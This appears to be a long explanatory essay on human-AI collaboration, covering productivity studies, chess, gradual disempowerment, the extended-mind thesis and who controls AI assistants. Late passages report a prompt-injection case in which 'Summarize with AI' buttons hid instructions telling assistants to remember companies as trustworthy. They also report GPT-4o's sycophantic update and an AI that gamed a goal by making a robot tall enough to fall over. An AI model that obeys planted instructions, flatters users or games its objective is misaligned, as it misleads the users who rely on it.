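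METR considers even these numbers unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on eight of them and 90 per cent on the other two. In total, it saves 22 of the 100 hours. If she leaves those two out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of 5 per cent instead of 22 per cent.

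Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some people off too. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped up these programmers by early 2026, and that the trial understates the speedup. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall time saving in the data at about 6 per cent. Filling in the missing tasks and people with assumptions chosen to favour AI raises the estimate to about 20 per cent.

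Programmers may have refused because they had learned from experience that AI saves them time, although the people in the first trial felt faster with AI when they weren't. They may also have come to dislike working without it, which one programmer compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The first trial, which was running in March 2025, found no gain in speed. The survey's figures are probably too high, although it asked about value rather than speed and covered different people.

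### What happened in chess

Chess has had strong computer players for longer than almost any other skilled activity, so it gives some idea of how a partnership between people and computers can change over time. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov later wrote that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

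"Freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of players and programs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited their better way of working. They knew what each program was good at, noticed when the programs recommended different moves, and had them analyze the right positions more deeply. People could still add something to the computers' play eight years after a computer had beaten the world champion.

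Chess programs then improved until their human partners had little left to correct. No one knows exactly when human-engine teams lost their advantage over engines alone, partly because few tournaments tested it, but an engine without a human partner finished first in a 2017 freestyle event. Engines are now far stronger than any human player, and a person who overrules one is nearly always making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, almost all top-level games end in draws.

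The partnership between people and chess programs remained useful for well over a decade after the machine's first victory, which counts against the idea that people become useless as soon as an AI overtakes them. It lasted because the programs had weaknesses that people could learn. Language models have such weaknesses too, but they have changed much faster than chess programs did, so someone who has learned one model's faults may find different ones in the next.

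Unlike most jobs, chess also has a fixed goal and rules that determine who has won. People still play it because most of them play for reasons other than producing the best possible moves. An employer who needs insurance claims decided has no such reason to keep a person involved.

### Why firms might drop the person

A person can make a human-AI pair more accurate and still be dropped from it. Suppose the clerk becomes so careful that she never overrides a right answer and catches half of the AI's errors. Reviewing a claim takes her five minutes, so at $30 an hour the insurer pays $2.50 per claim, or $2,500 for 1,000 claims.

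If the AI is 98 per cent accurate, she prevents 10 errors for $2,500, or $250 each. The insurer will keep her if a wrong decision typically costs it more than $250. If the AI reaches 99.8 per cent, she prevents one error for the same $2,500. She is as good as ever, and the pair is still better than the AI alone, but most insurers would stop paying for the review. They might stop sooner if customers prefer an instant answer.

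Weston and Foerster's plan to keep people in AI research faces the same pressure as the advisory systems that Gwern expects to lose out to independent agents. If competition works this way everywhere, close collaboration with AI may be a stage that each occupation passes through after AI becomes useful and before it can do the work alone.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this to public institutions. An office that regards human judgement as an expensive bottleneck has good reason to remove it, and after enough years nobody there has the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions. The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it happens. It does identify a risk that the insurer's calculation leaves out, because the clerk who reviews claims is also the person who would notice if the AI got worse. By the time the insurer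 needs her again, she may have lost the skill or left.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They think people could permanently lose control through many separate decisions that each seem sensible. No AI system would have to seize power, as one does in most accounts of AI catastrophe.

They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't function without them. Workers can strike or resign. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army. AI could weaken this in several places at once:

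1. Firms replace workers with AI, so less of the economy's income reaches people as wages, and fewer people have a say in what firms do.
2. Governments raise more of their money from automated businesses and do more of their work with AI. They have less to lose by ignoring citizens.
3. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want and whom they vote for.
4. Each change makes the others harder to undo. For example, automated firms can lobby for laws that favour them, and voters with little economic weight are in a poor position to resist.

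*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that tight coupling protects people by keeping them involved. A team of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects values the people wouldn't have expressed by themselves. If such teams take over important work, that work drifts away from human values even with a person involved in every step.

Some critics argue that people don't need to work to prosper. Retired people live on savings, investments and pensions, and the owners of automated companies could do the same on a larger scale. On this view, the real danger is that a few owners end up with everything, which would be a disaster for most people but would leave some people in control. However, property is secure only while the government is willing to protect it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that willingness to weaken. Retired people also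 have some protection because they can vote and have working relatives whom the economy needs.

Another critic points out that many kings gave up their power peacefully, but only after they had seen what happened to monarchs who resisted. By analogy, people would surrender peacefully to AI systems only if AI had already taken other countries by force, which is the familiar story of a violent takeover. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts more of the paper, including its point that AI would remove a limit on culture. Until now, a culture that left its people unable to work would have failed.

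Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out politics. In his reading, they describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, demand laws and sometimes reverse a trend. They may do so long before the technology arrives, just as savers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he adds that technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them.

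Jedlička is surely right that people will resist. In 2026, legislators and even some heads of AI companies called for limits. But resistance often works because others depend on the people who resist. A dockers' strike, for example, closes a port only if the port can't run without dockers. So his objection is strongest now, while firms and governments still depend on human labour, and would weaken around the time Kulveit and colleagues expect the worst effects.

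### Work that people can't hand over

All of this applies only when an answer is right or wrong regardless of what the person thinks of it, and many tasks aren't like that. If Ruth is choosing music for her father's funeral, an AI can suggest pieces and even predict which one she will pick. But it can't be right about the best choice while she disagrees, because her agreement is a large part of what makes the choice right. The same goes for the aims of a research project or the look of someone's house. In such cases, overriding the AI doesn't reduce accuracy.

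Another reason to keep a person involved is that someone has to be held responsible. A court can't imprison a program, and many countries require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a judge to pass sentence. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in their 2024 review that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. In those cases, the fair comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and people do better with AI.

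Neither reason guarantees people much work. A hospital could satisfy the law by having one doctor sign a thousand prescriptions a day without exercising any judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should deliberately move into specifying what they want, verifying results and overseeing systems, but adds that this shift has so far barely appeared in job data. Verification, which is the clerk's job, is the least secure of these roles because it becomes less valuable as the AI improves.

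AI is less likely to take over deciding what people want, but that work may not take long. Even if engineers one day left every flood forecast to an AI, villagers would still have to decide whether to build a higher wall and lose their view of the river, or accept a flood every fifty years. Ruth could help them understand the choice, but that might take only one evening, and they might not speak to her or the AI again for ten years.

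## When does an AI assistant count as part of its user's mind?

Experiments on complementarity treat the person and the AI as two partners and compare their scores. According to the extended mind thesis, some of these pairs are a single thinker, so testing the person "alone" is like testing her without part of her brain. Clark and Chalmers argued for the thesis together, though Clark believed it more strongly.

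### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

"The Extended Mind" begins with Tetris players who rotate shapes with a button instead of in their heads. It then adds a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. To say that this difference settles the matter is to assume what needs to be proved.

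The rule behind this argument, that whatever would count as thinking inside the head also counts outside it, is now called the parity principle.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about mental processing from a more contentious one, that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers support the second claim by comparing Otto, who relies on a notebook, with Inga, whose memory is normal. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art and walk to the museum on 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address, while Otto looks it up in his notebook. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was available to guide her when she needed it, and Otto's notebook entry was just as available to him.

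Clark and Chalmers argue that saying Otto only believed the address was in his notebook adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does. We don't explain Inga's trip to 53rd Street by saying that she believed her memory contained the address.

They answer several other attempts to distinguish the two cases. Otto's notebook could be stolen, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read in the dark, just as Inga can't recall an address while she is asleep. Otto has to look at a page to get his information, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they still seem to be memories.

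### Ruth's assistant and the four conditions

Clark and Chalmers don't think people believe everything they could look up. They list four features that make Otto's case clear, and Ruth's assistant has some of them.

Otto always has his notebook with him, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it might help. Ruth's assistant runs all day at her desk, but she may have no signal when she visits a river gauge. If she often makes decisions there without it, its records count less clearly as her beliefs.

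Otto can also get at the information easily. The assistant does well here, since it can mention the faulty gauge before Ruth thinks to ask. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman called Lucy whose brain has a poor connection to her memory. She still believes what she can retrieve, but they would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it and often failed. Ruth faces the same struggle when she has to reword a question four times before the assistant finds the right note.

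Otto accepts what he reads automatically. Ruth does the same with the note about the gauge, but she checks the assistant's advice on statistics.

Finally, Otto consciously accepted the information at some point, which is why it is in the notebook. Ruth told the assistant about the faulty sensor, so that note meets this condition, but a summary of a paper she has never read does not.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about this last condition, because people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. But without it, someone whose assistant can answer almost anything might count as having beliefs about almost anything. If Ruth would readily accept the assistant's answer to a question about Mongolian tax law, she might already count as believing that answer, though she has never thought about the subject. Critics call this problem cognitive bloat.

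The conditions therefore apply to particular uses of the assistant. Clark and Chalmers similarly allow that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold that customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, but not their beliefs about politics. They doubt that the Internet as a whole would qualify unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

### Influence, dependence and feeling

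Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that influencing thought is different from being part of it. A pencil helps a mathematician add two and two, but the pencil doesn't think that they make four. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of inferring that a tool is part of a mind (constitutes it) from the fact that the two are coupled, so philosophers call this the coupling-constitution objection.

Clark replies that no single part of a thinking system has to think, and that a brain cell doesn't know any arithmetic either. He also accepts that coupling isn't enough by itself, and says the outside part must play the right role in guiding thought and action. This answers the pencil objection but leaves open which roles count. On his view, a company can't show that its assistant is part of people's minds just by showing that it has a large effect on them.

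*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) offers a less radical way to describe the same cases. It contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, in which thinking happens inside a person but depends heavily on their surroundings. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He can find her by looking for something that moves, so he doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room. On the embedded view, the room makes his thinking easier but isn't part of it.

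Rupert adds that one thing can be needed to understand another without being part of it. A historian can't fully explain Germany's invasion of Poland without discussing the German economy of the 1920s, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion. He says that if the embedded view explains people's behaviour equally well, we should prefer it because it changes less of what we already think about minds. *Direct input variables* takes a similar position. It accepts that some objects play a special role in how the brain predicts the world, but denies that they extend the mind.

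Clark and Chalmers would answer that their explanation is simpler, since it leaves out the extra step about the notebook. This argument works for Otto because his notebook stays the same. If an update to the assistant's model leads Ruth to start including the faulty gauge, we may have to mention the assistant to explain the change. So simplicity is a weaker reason to count an AI assistant as part of its user's mind than to count a notebook.

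Dror and Harnad (2008) raise a different objection in *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*. They take mental states to be felt states, and think a felt state spread over a person and her tools is as improbable as the US government having a migraine. A telescope lets an astronomer see further, but only the light that reaches her eye affects what she experiences. In their view, calculators, books and search engines extend thinking in the same way. If someone defines "cognitive" broadly enough to include these tools, the word no longer refers to anything mental.

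Clark and Chalmers grant that experiences may depend only on the brain. Their argument concerns beliefs a person isn't thinking about at the time, such as Inga's belief about the museum while she is asleep. If only felt states counted as mental, she would lose nearly all her beliefs every night. Dror and Harnad can reply that her sleeping brain still belongs to the mechanism that produces her feelings. They also allow that a piece of brain could work outside the skull over a wireless link, which they would call a spread-out body. But they have to explain why a wireless link to a piece of brain is internal while a wireless link to an assistant is only input. The difference is fairly clear while Ruth reads from a screen, but it would be less clear if she had an implant.

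### Different jobs instead of the same job

Many tools are useful because they do things a brain doesn't, whereas the parity principle suggests that a good extension does what a brain would do. A written list, unlike a memory, doesn't fade or blend with last week's list. From around 2010, philosophers in what John Sutton called the "second wave" of the extended mind stopped requiring outside resources to work like the brain and looked at how different resources combine. Sutton's examples include exograms, memory records stored outside the body, as *Enacting Media* explains. Richard Menary, who calls his version cognitive integration, emphasises that people learn to think by working with things such as written numbers.

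*Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* connects this idea to Horvitz's work on mixed-initiative systems, which also tried to give the person and the machine the parts that suited each. Complementarity can also mean better results, which the philosophers' complementary roles don't guarantee. An insurance clerk and an AI can do quite different jobs and still make more mistakes together than the AI would alone.

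Once sameness is no longer the test, something else has to separate close integration from ordinary tool use. Richard Heersmink proposed in 2015 that integration varies along several dimensions, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, summarise. Ruth's assistant and Otto's notebook might compare like this:

| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Ruth's assistant |
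|---|---|---|
| Reliability: is it there when needed? | Nearly always | Only with a connection and a working service |
| Durability: how long does the relationship last? | Years | Months so far, and the company could end it |
| Trust | Complete | Depends on the subject |
| Ease of use: can the person forget about the tool? | Yes | Often, but not when she has to word a difficult request |
| Clarity: does the person understand what it provides? | Yes, he wrote it | She understands the notes but not the code |
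| Flow of information | He writes, then reads later | Both affect each other continually |
| Individualisation: does it fit this person? | Completely | Closely, through its memory of her projects |
| Transformation: does it change how the person thinks? | Somewhat | A good deal, since its plots suggest new questions |

Information flows more tightly between Ruth and the assistant than between Otto and his notebook, but trust and reliability are less secure. Heersmink's approach describes this mixture well, but it sets no threshold for how much integration makes something part of a mind, so a philosopher who wants a yes-or-no answer still has to choose one.

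### The problem of trusting an AI

Otto accepts what is written in his notebook without checking it. Margondai and colleagues point out that language models' wrong answers often sound confident, so people shouldn't accept them automatically. A careful user therefore doesn't meet the third condition, which requires automatic acceptance. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a model used well is something its user consults, not an extension of her mind.

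Oddly, this condition would make an assistant part of someone's mind mainly when that person used it badly. A careless colleague of Ruth's who accepts whatever his assistant tells him would meet the condition, but Ruth doesn't.

A looser condition could instead require a person to accept a record unless she has some reason to doubt it. People don't accept everything they remember either. If Inga hadn't visited the museum for ten years, she might check the address before leaving, but she would still have believed it before she checked. Ruth would meet this looser condition for her own notes, though probably not for new statistical advice.

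Gertler's distinction matters here too, because Clark and Chalmers give their four conditions for beliefs, and their claim about processing is less demanding. Someone who does long multiplication on paper may check every line, yet on their account the paper is still part of how she works out the answer. Similarly, an assistant that Ruth argues with all afternoon could be part of how she reaches a conclusion, even if she doesn't automatically believe anything it says.

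Automatic acceptance is risky even with simple records. In a 2019 University of Waterloo study described by New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the list all along. Clark and Chalmers left open whether Otto would believe something that another person had added to his notebook, but these volunteers did believe such an addition.

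José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold define an AI extender as an AI system coupled so closely to a person's thinking that removing it removes an ability. As Margondai and colleagues explain, the definition doesn't require automatic acceptance. Unlike a notebook, an extender adapts and has considerable abilities of its own, so its user may lose the ability it extends, become dependent on it or be open to manipulation through it. Ruth's assistant seems to qualify, since without it she couldn't maintain her plotting program. But she also couldn't do much at night without her desk lamp, so the definition depends mostly on how closely a tool is coupled to her thinking, which again raises Heersmink's question of degree.

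Some systems have a part that is much more like a notebook. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes "Digital Andy", a language model that retrieves material from Clark's writings before answering questions about the extended mind. The researchers gave the model an outside store to consult rather than retraining it, which raises the question of whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system.

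Suppose Ruth's assistant consists of a store of notes and a model that selects from them and puts the results into words. She can read the notes, correct them and expect them to stay as she left them, so there is a fairly good case that they are like Otto's notebook. The case for the model is weaker, because it may leave out the note she needs.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources. On this view, human minds weren't self-contained before AI, and it makes more sense to ask which systems to build than whether to build any. The history of tool use he appeals to is a good reason not to treat all reliance on tools as a loss. It gives less guidance about AI in particular, because notebooks and slide rules never composed arguments for their users. Clark doesn't regard the change AI brings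 as good or bad in itself but, according to New Scientist, worries that people will be vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack takes the services away.

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes another condition, maintainability. Clark and Chalmers seem to assume that the person decides whether a tool is good enough to rely on. Oliveira thinks the person must also remain able to decide this after she and the tool are coupled. An AI might pass every test at first but later influence her so much that she can no longer judge it fairly.

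He is particularly concerned about systems that pursue their own interpretation of a goal. In an experiment by David Ha, an AI had to get a two-legged virtual robot from one point to another, and could alter the robot's body. The AI made the robot so tall that it could reach the second point by falling over. Ha could see what had gone wrong, but Ruth might not notice if her assistant, told to "make my work go faster", steered her away from difficult rivers.

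Oliveira's maintainability condition is a sensible test of when an assistant is safe to rely on, but a weaker test of whether it is part of the user's mind. Inga can't step back from her memory and decide whether to keep relying on it. She can notice some of its mistakes, but she uses the same brain to look for them. If her memory is part of her mind anyway, the parity principle gives no reason to demand more of a tool.

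### Thoughts with two authors

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI needs its own category. Earlier theorists assumed that a tool was better integrated if its user hardly noticed it, because it seemed to respond directly to what she wanted. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. She may feel completely in control even though the racket is making some of the decisions.

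Their term is "midtended" cognition, which lies between what a person intends and what extends beyond her. It occurs when contributions from a generative system become part of how a person intentionally makes something, while she keeps some sense of being its author. For example, a woman says of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, "He's inspiring, but his writing is too…" and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker finishes her sentence with it because it is exactly what she meant. An AI trained on her emails and papers could do the same while she types.

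Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such exchanges by their width and depth. Width is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how small the pieces are that the person and the system exchange. Exchanges of whole works or paragraphs are shallow and amount to conversation. Midtended cognition starts at about the level of single words and extends down to movements too quick to notice. Connections to the body and brain are deeper still.

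By this measure, Ruth's exchanges with her assistant are wide, because it remembers her projects, but mostly shallow. They are having a conversation when it returns a finished plotting program, no matter how often this happens. But if it completes her sentence and she keeps going, the sentence may be midtended. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare this to jazz musicians improvising together, although they don't think current AI has its own purposes, as a musician does.

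The weak point of midtended cognition is its reliance on a sense of authorship. Its proponents acknowledge that people may adopt an AI's words because they would have said something similar, but also out of laziness or fear that their own words would be worse. Suppose Ruth means to write that a trend is "possible", and the assistant offers "likely". She accepts it, and by the next paragraph she feels that the judgement was her own. This would still meet the definition. The concept describes how people and AI can write together, but Ruth's feeling of authorship can't show that the thought was hers.

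### Gradual Cognitive Externalization

Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, makes a bolder claim. Developers now publish files that tell AI agents how to imitate a colleague's writing or a supervisor's advice, and one is even meant to preserve a person after death. Zhao accepts that most are only fixed descriptions. But he argues that an AI that keeps learning from its user can move from modelling her thinking to being part of it. It must meet three criteria:

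1. **Bidirectional adaptation.** The AI learns how this particular user makes decisions, and she changes in ways that depend on this particular AI. Losing it must harm her performance more than switching between equivalent tools would. Zhao suggests that this should last at least six months.
2. **Functional equivalence.** People can't tell the AI's output from the user's. It also copes with new situations about as consistently as she does, and its internal structure matches hers, for example by treating as similar the options that she finds similar.
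3. **Causal coupling.** Changing the AI changes what the user does next, and affects her differently from other people because it has learned about her.

A researcher could test the third criterion by randomly altering what the AI does. In symbols, coupling requires that

P(user's next state | researcher sets the AI's state) ≠ P(user's next state)

Zhao builds on Clark and Chalmers, but he classes a notebook as storage, the lowest of his five levels, which he treats as mere tool use. So Otto's notebook, their original example of an extended mind, wouldn't count. The second criterion also brings back the requirement of sameness that the second wave dropped. When Ruth's assistant writes code that she could never have written, it isn't reproducing any ability of hers, so it is unclear whether writing that code brings the assistant closer to being part of her mind.

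Zhao tracks progress with a score, E, which divides the AI's performance on a set of mental tasks by the person's original performance, after weighting each task by its importance. Suppose scheduling has a weight of 0.2 for Ruth, letters 0.3 and choosing research questions 0.5. If she scores 1 on each and the assistant scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, then:

E = (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.52

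An E score of at least 0.5 corresponds to the level that Zhao calls Substitutive. But E measures what the assistant can do by itself, so an identical copy in a rival's office would have the same score. A high score alone shows that the assistant could replace much of what Ruth does, not that it extends her mind.

In one of Zhao's examples, a company uses an employee's messages, procedures and records of past decisions to build an agent that answers colleagues and approves routine requests on her behalf. Zhao says this process satisfies all three criteria, although he also places current versions on the two levels he calls tool use. If the employee leaves and the agent keeps working for the company, the company has extracted her way of thinking without extending it, because she can no longer use the agent to think.

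His framework makes five predictions:

| Prediction | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| AI will predict users' decisions | It does nearly as well as users predicting their own |
| AI's messages will pass for human ones | Judges can't tell them apart better than chance |
| Long-term users will come to think more like their AI | The two share as much information as human collaborators do |
| Users and AI will change together | Changes in one correlate with changes in the other |
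| AI will recognise stress, tiredness and mood | It does about as well as a human observer |

For the first, Zhao supposes that people correctly predict 75 per cent of their own scheduling decisions, and that this figure varies by 8 per cent between individuals. The AI would then need to reach 75 × (1 − 0.08) = 69 per cent. He considers the last prediction the most speculative.

A speechwriter who had worked for a senator for ten years might pass all five tests. She could predict his decisions, write letters indistinguishable from his, and see when he was tired, and they could pick up each other's habits. Clark and Chalmers might allow that she was part of his mind, while most people would say that she was very good at her job. Both descriptions are consistent with the predictions, so the tests can't show which is right.

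The evidence so far doesn't fully support the predictions. Zhao cites one study in which programmers reorganised their work around GitHub Copilot, and another in which writing with a language model shifted people's opinions. He acknowledges that neither study measured all the conditions for bidirectional adaptation, and that both effects might come from people fixing on the first answer they see or losing skill. The studies support coupling, but they don't show that the AI has become part of anyone's mind.

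Zhao relies on philosophy for the remaining step. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mental ability is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. He also assumes that, for the abilities in question, everything that matters to the job shows in behaviour. Critics reply that even a perfect model of the weather isn't weather. Zhao answers that a weather model sits outside the atmosphere, while the AI affects the person it models. But a model can affect what it models without being an instance of it, as a traffic app does when it redirects drivers and changes the traffic it predicts.

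He says it would count against his view if, for instance, an AI matched a user on the tasks it had learned but failed at related tasks that she finds easy. Testing for this would be useful, and a failure would show that the AI lacked part of her ability. But if the AI passed, someone who rejects functionalism could still call it an excellent model of her ability.

### What depends on the answer

Interfering with an assistant could be more serious if the assistant is part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If Ruth's notes are part of her memory, deleting them seems more like injuring her than damaging her property, and that difference may eventually matter legally.

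Whether the assistant is part of Ruth's mind also affects what counts as her ability. Suppose she forecasts floods better than ever with the assistant but worse than before without it. On the extended view, Ruth has improved, because the assistant is part of her. On Rupert's view, she has become less able but has a better tool. Both views fit these results, and whichever is right, an employer who sends her to a village with no internet connection needs to know how well she forecasts without the assistant.

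Most of the harms of dependence can occur whether or not the assistant is part of the user's mind. Rupert's view and Clark's both predict that Ruth would struggle if the company withdrew the assistant, because embedded thinking also depends heavily on its surroundings. In either case, the assistant could also weaken her skills or mislead her.

Becoming part of Ruth's mind would not make the assistant more trustworthy either. People's own memories are sometimes wrong, and Clark and Chalmers count the mistaken belief that sends Otto's twin to 51st Street as fully his. Ruth would have the same reasons to check a doubtful flood forecast if she had worked it out entirely in her head.

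## Who controls an assistant that a person thinks with?

Otto owns his notebook, but Ruth's notes are on a company's servers, and so is the model that uses them. The company can change the model, read the notes, raise the price or end the service, and she has no good way to check what it has done.

Who controls the assistant matters for the user's autonomy, which is her capacity to form and act on beliefs and aims that she would, on reflection, consider her own. She may be unable to carry out plans she made with the assistant if it disappears. If it changes without her noticing, she can keep working, but someone else's decision may now be shaping her aims.

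### How other people can affect an assistant

A company can change a model overnight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI reversed the update within days. It said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users noticed this change because it was obvious. If an update made Ruth's assistant call trends "likely" slightly more often, she might not notice for months, and she would have no older version to compare it with.

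Advertisers may also pay for influence. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner hesitating over a wine list when her AI glasses whisper the name of a wine whose maker has paid for the suggestion. She might have picked it anyway, so she can't tell whether the choice was hers. They call the trade in such moments an "intention economy". Advertising in real assistants has so far been more open. OpenAI began testing labelled ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said they wouldn't influence its answers. Outsiders would find that promise hard to check because they can't see how ChatGPT would answer if OpenAI sold no ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose which ads they see, though not in every country.

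Courts can get access to stored conversations. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI had to keep saving deleted conversations until late September. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details might do little to hide Ruth's identity, since few other people study the same tributaries.

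Outsiders can even change an assistant's memory through the material it reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and other people's documents as the same kind of text, so it may follow an instruction hidden in a document. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that more than 30 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button produced a summary but also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft counted attempts, so it is unclear how many people got different advice as a result. The trick resembles the extra word in the Waterloo volunteers' lists, except that a false memory in an assistant could affect many later answers.

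Outages can be accidental. ChatGPT was down or unreliable for over ten hours on 10 June 2025, after a routine update disconnected some of OpenAI's servers from the network. On 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, blocked both ChatGPT and Claude for many users, so a second assistant wouldn't necessarily have helped Ruth that day.

If Ruth switches assistants, she can take only part of the old one with her. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that imports memories from rival assistants. The user asks her old assistant to list what it has stored about her, then pastes the list into Claude. This would preserve a fact such as the gauge being faulty. But Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that memory features preserve a model of the user but lose the environment she worked in. Ruth would still have to learn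 how the new assistant responds to her, and she couldn't easily tell what was missing from the list.

### Is tampering with someone's device an assault?

On the extended view, stealing someone's phone would be "more akin to assault" than theft, as Chalmers puts it in a passage that Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, set out the argument in full:

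1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. Devices can be such parts if they are properly integrated into her thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising an integrated device can plausibly be personal assault.

Carter and Palermos support the first step with a British legal precedent that bodily injury can include injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They take this to suggest that what a part does matters more than what it is made of. But the precedent still refers to parts of the body, and they acknowledge that those who wrote it probably never considered anything else.

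For the second step, they require continuous feedback between the person and the device. A shopping list fails this test because it affects the shopper but she doesn't affect it in return. Ruth's assistant would pass easily, so the case for counting it as part of her mind is stronger under this test than under Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust.

In Carter and Palermos's main example, the same malicious program ruins two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the other belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit how he thinks. They conclude that only the second person has been assaulted.

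He has lost more, but that doesn't make it assault. If a vandal burns one writer's blank notebook and another's nearly finished novel, the second writer suffers far more, but most people would call both acts destruction of property. The example shows that a court should consider more than the price of a laptop, but it gives less reason to call the crime assault.

A stronger example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colours and has an antenna attached to his skull that turns them into sound. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask us to suppose that the officers had damaged only the antenna, so that he heard the wrong sound for every colour. Calling this property damage would seem absurd. But the antenna is attached to his body and gives him a sense he uses all day, so we can learn little from the example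 about a service that Ruth reaches through a screen.

One objection is that people can replace devices but not limbs. Carter and Palermos reply that cutting off someone's bionic arm would still be assault even if a shop sold identical ones. They accept that backups make damage to a laptop less serious for now, but say the same problem then arises with attacks on people's online accounts. Their reply is stronger for an AI assistant, because Ruth can keep a copy of her notes but only the company can restore the model.

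The argument applies better to hackers than to companies, because assault requires intent. A company that retires a model to save money isn't trying to injure anyone. Carter and Palermos suggest that technology companies may owe users much more protection than they have assumed, but present extended assault only as an idea worth serious consideration.

Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights*, also covers threats to mental privacy and freedom of thought, according to New Books Network's *S. Orestis Palermos, "Cyborg Rights"*. In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Capriati (2026) worries that rethinking these concepts could lead to "undue assimilation". The laptop example shows how, since it puts a malicious program in the same category as a punch.

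### Should morality decide what counts as part of a mind?

If the extended view leads to better laws, that might seem a reason to accept it. Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, examines the assault argument with this possible advantage in mind. *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) argues more generally that scientific and ethical reasons favor the extended view over the embedded one, on which tools support thinking but are not part of it.

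The philosophers Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza take a similar position. They think the two sides have reached a stalemate that more metaphysics won't resolve, so they compare the ethical implications of the two views. They prefer the extended view because they consider it more inclusive and progressive. For example, someone who relies on a notebook because of dementia would be seen as having a memory that works differently rather than one that has failed.

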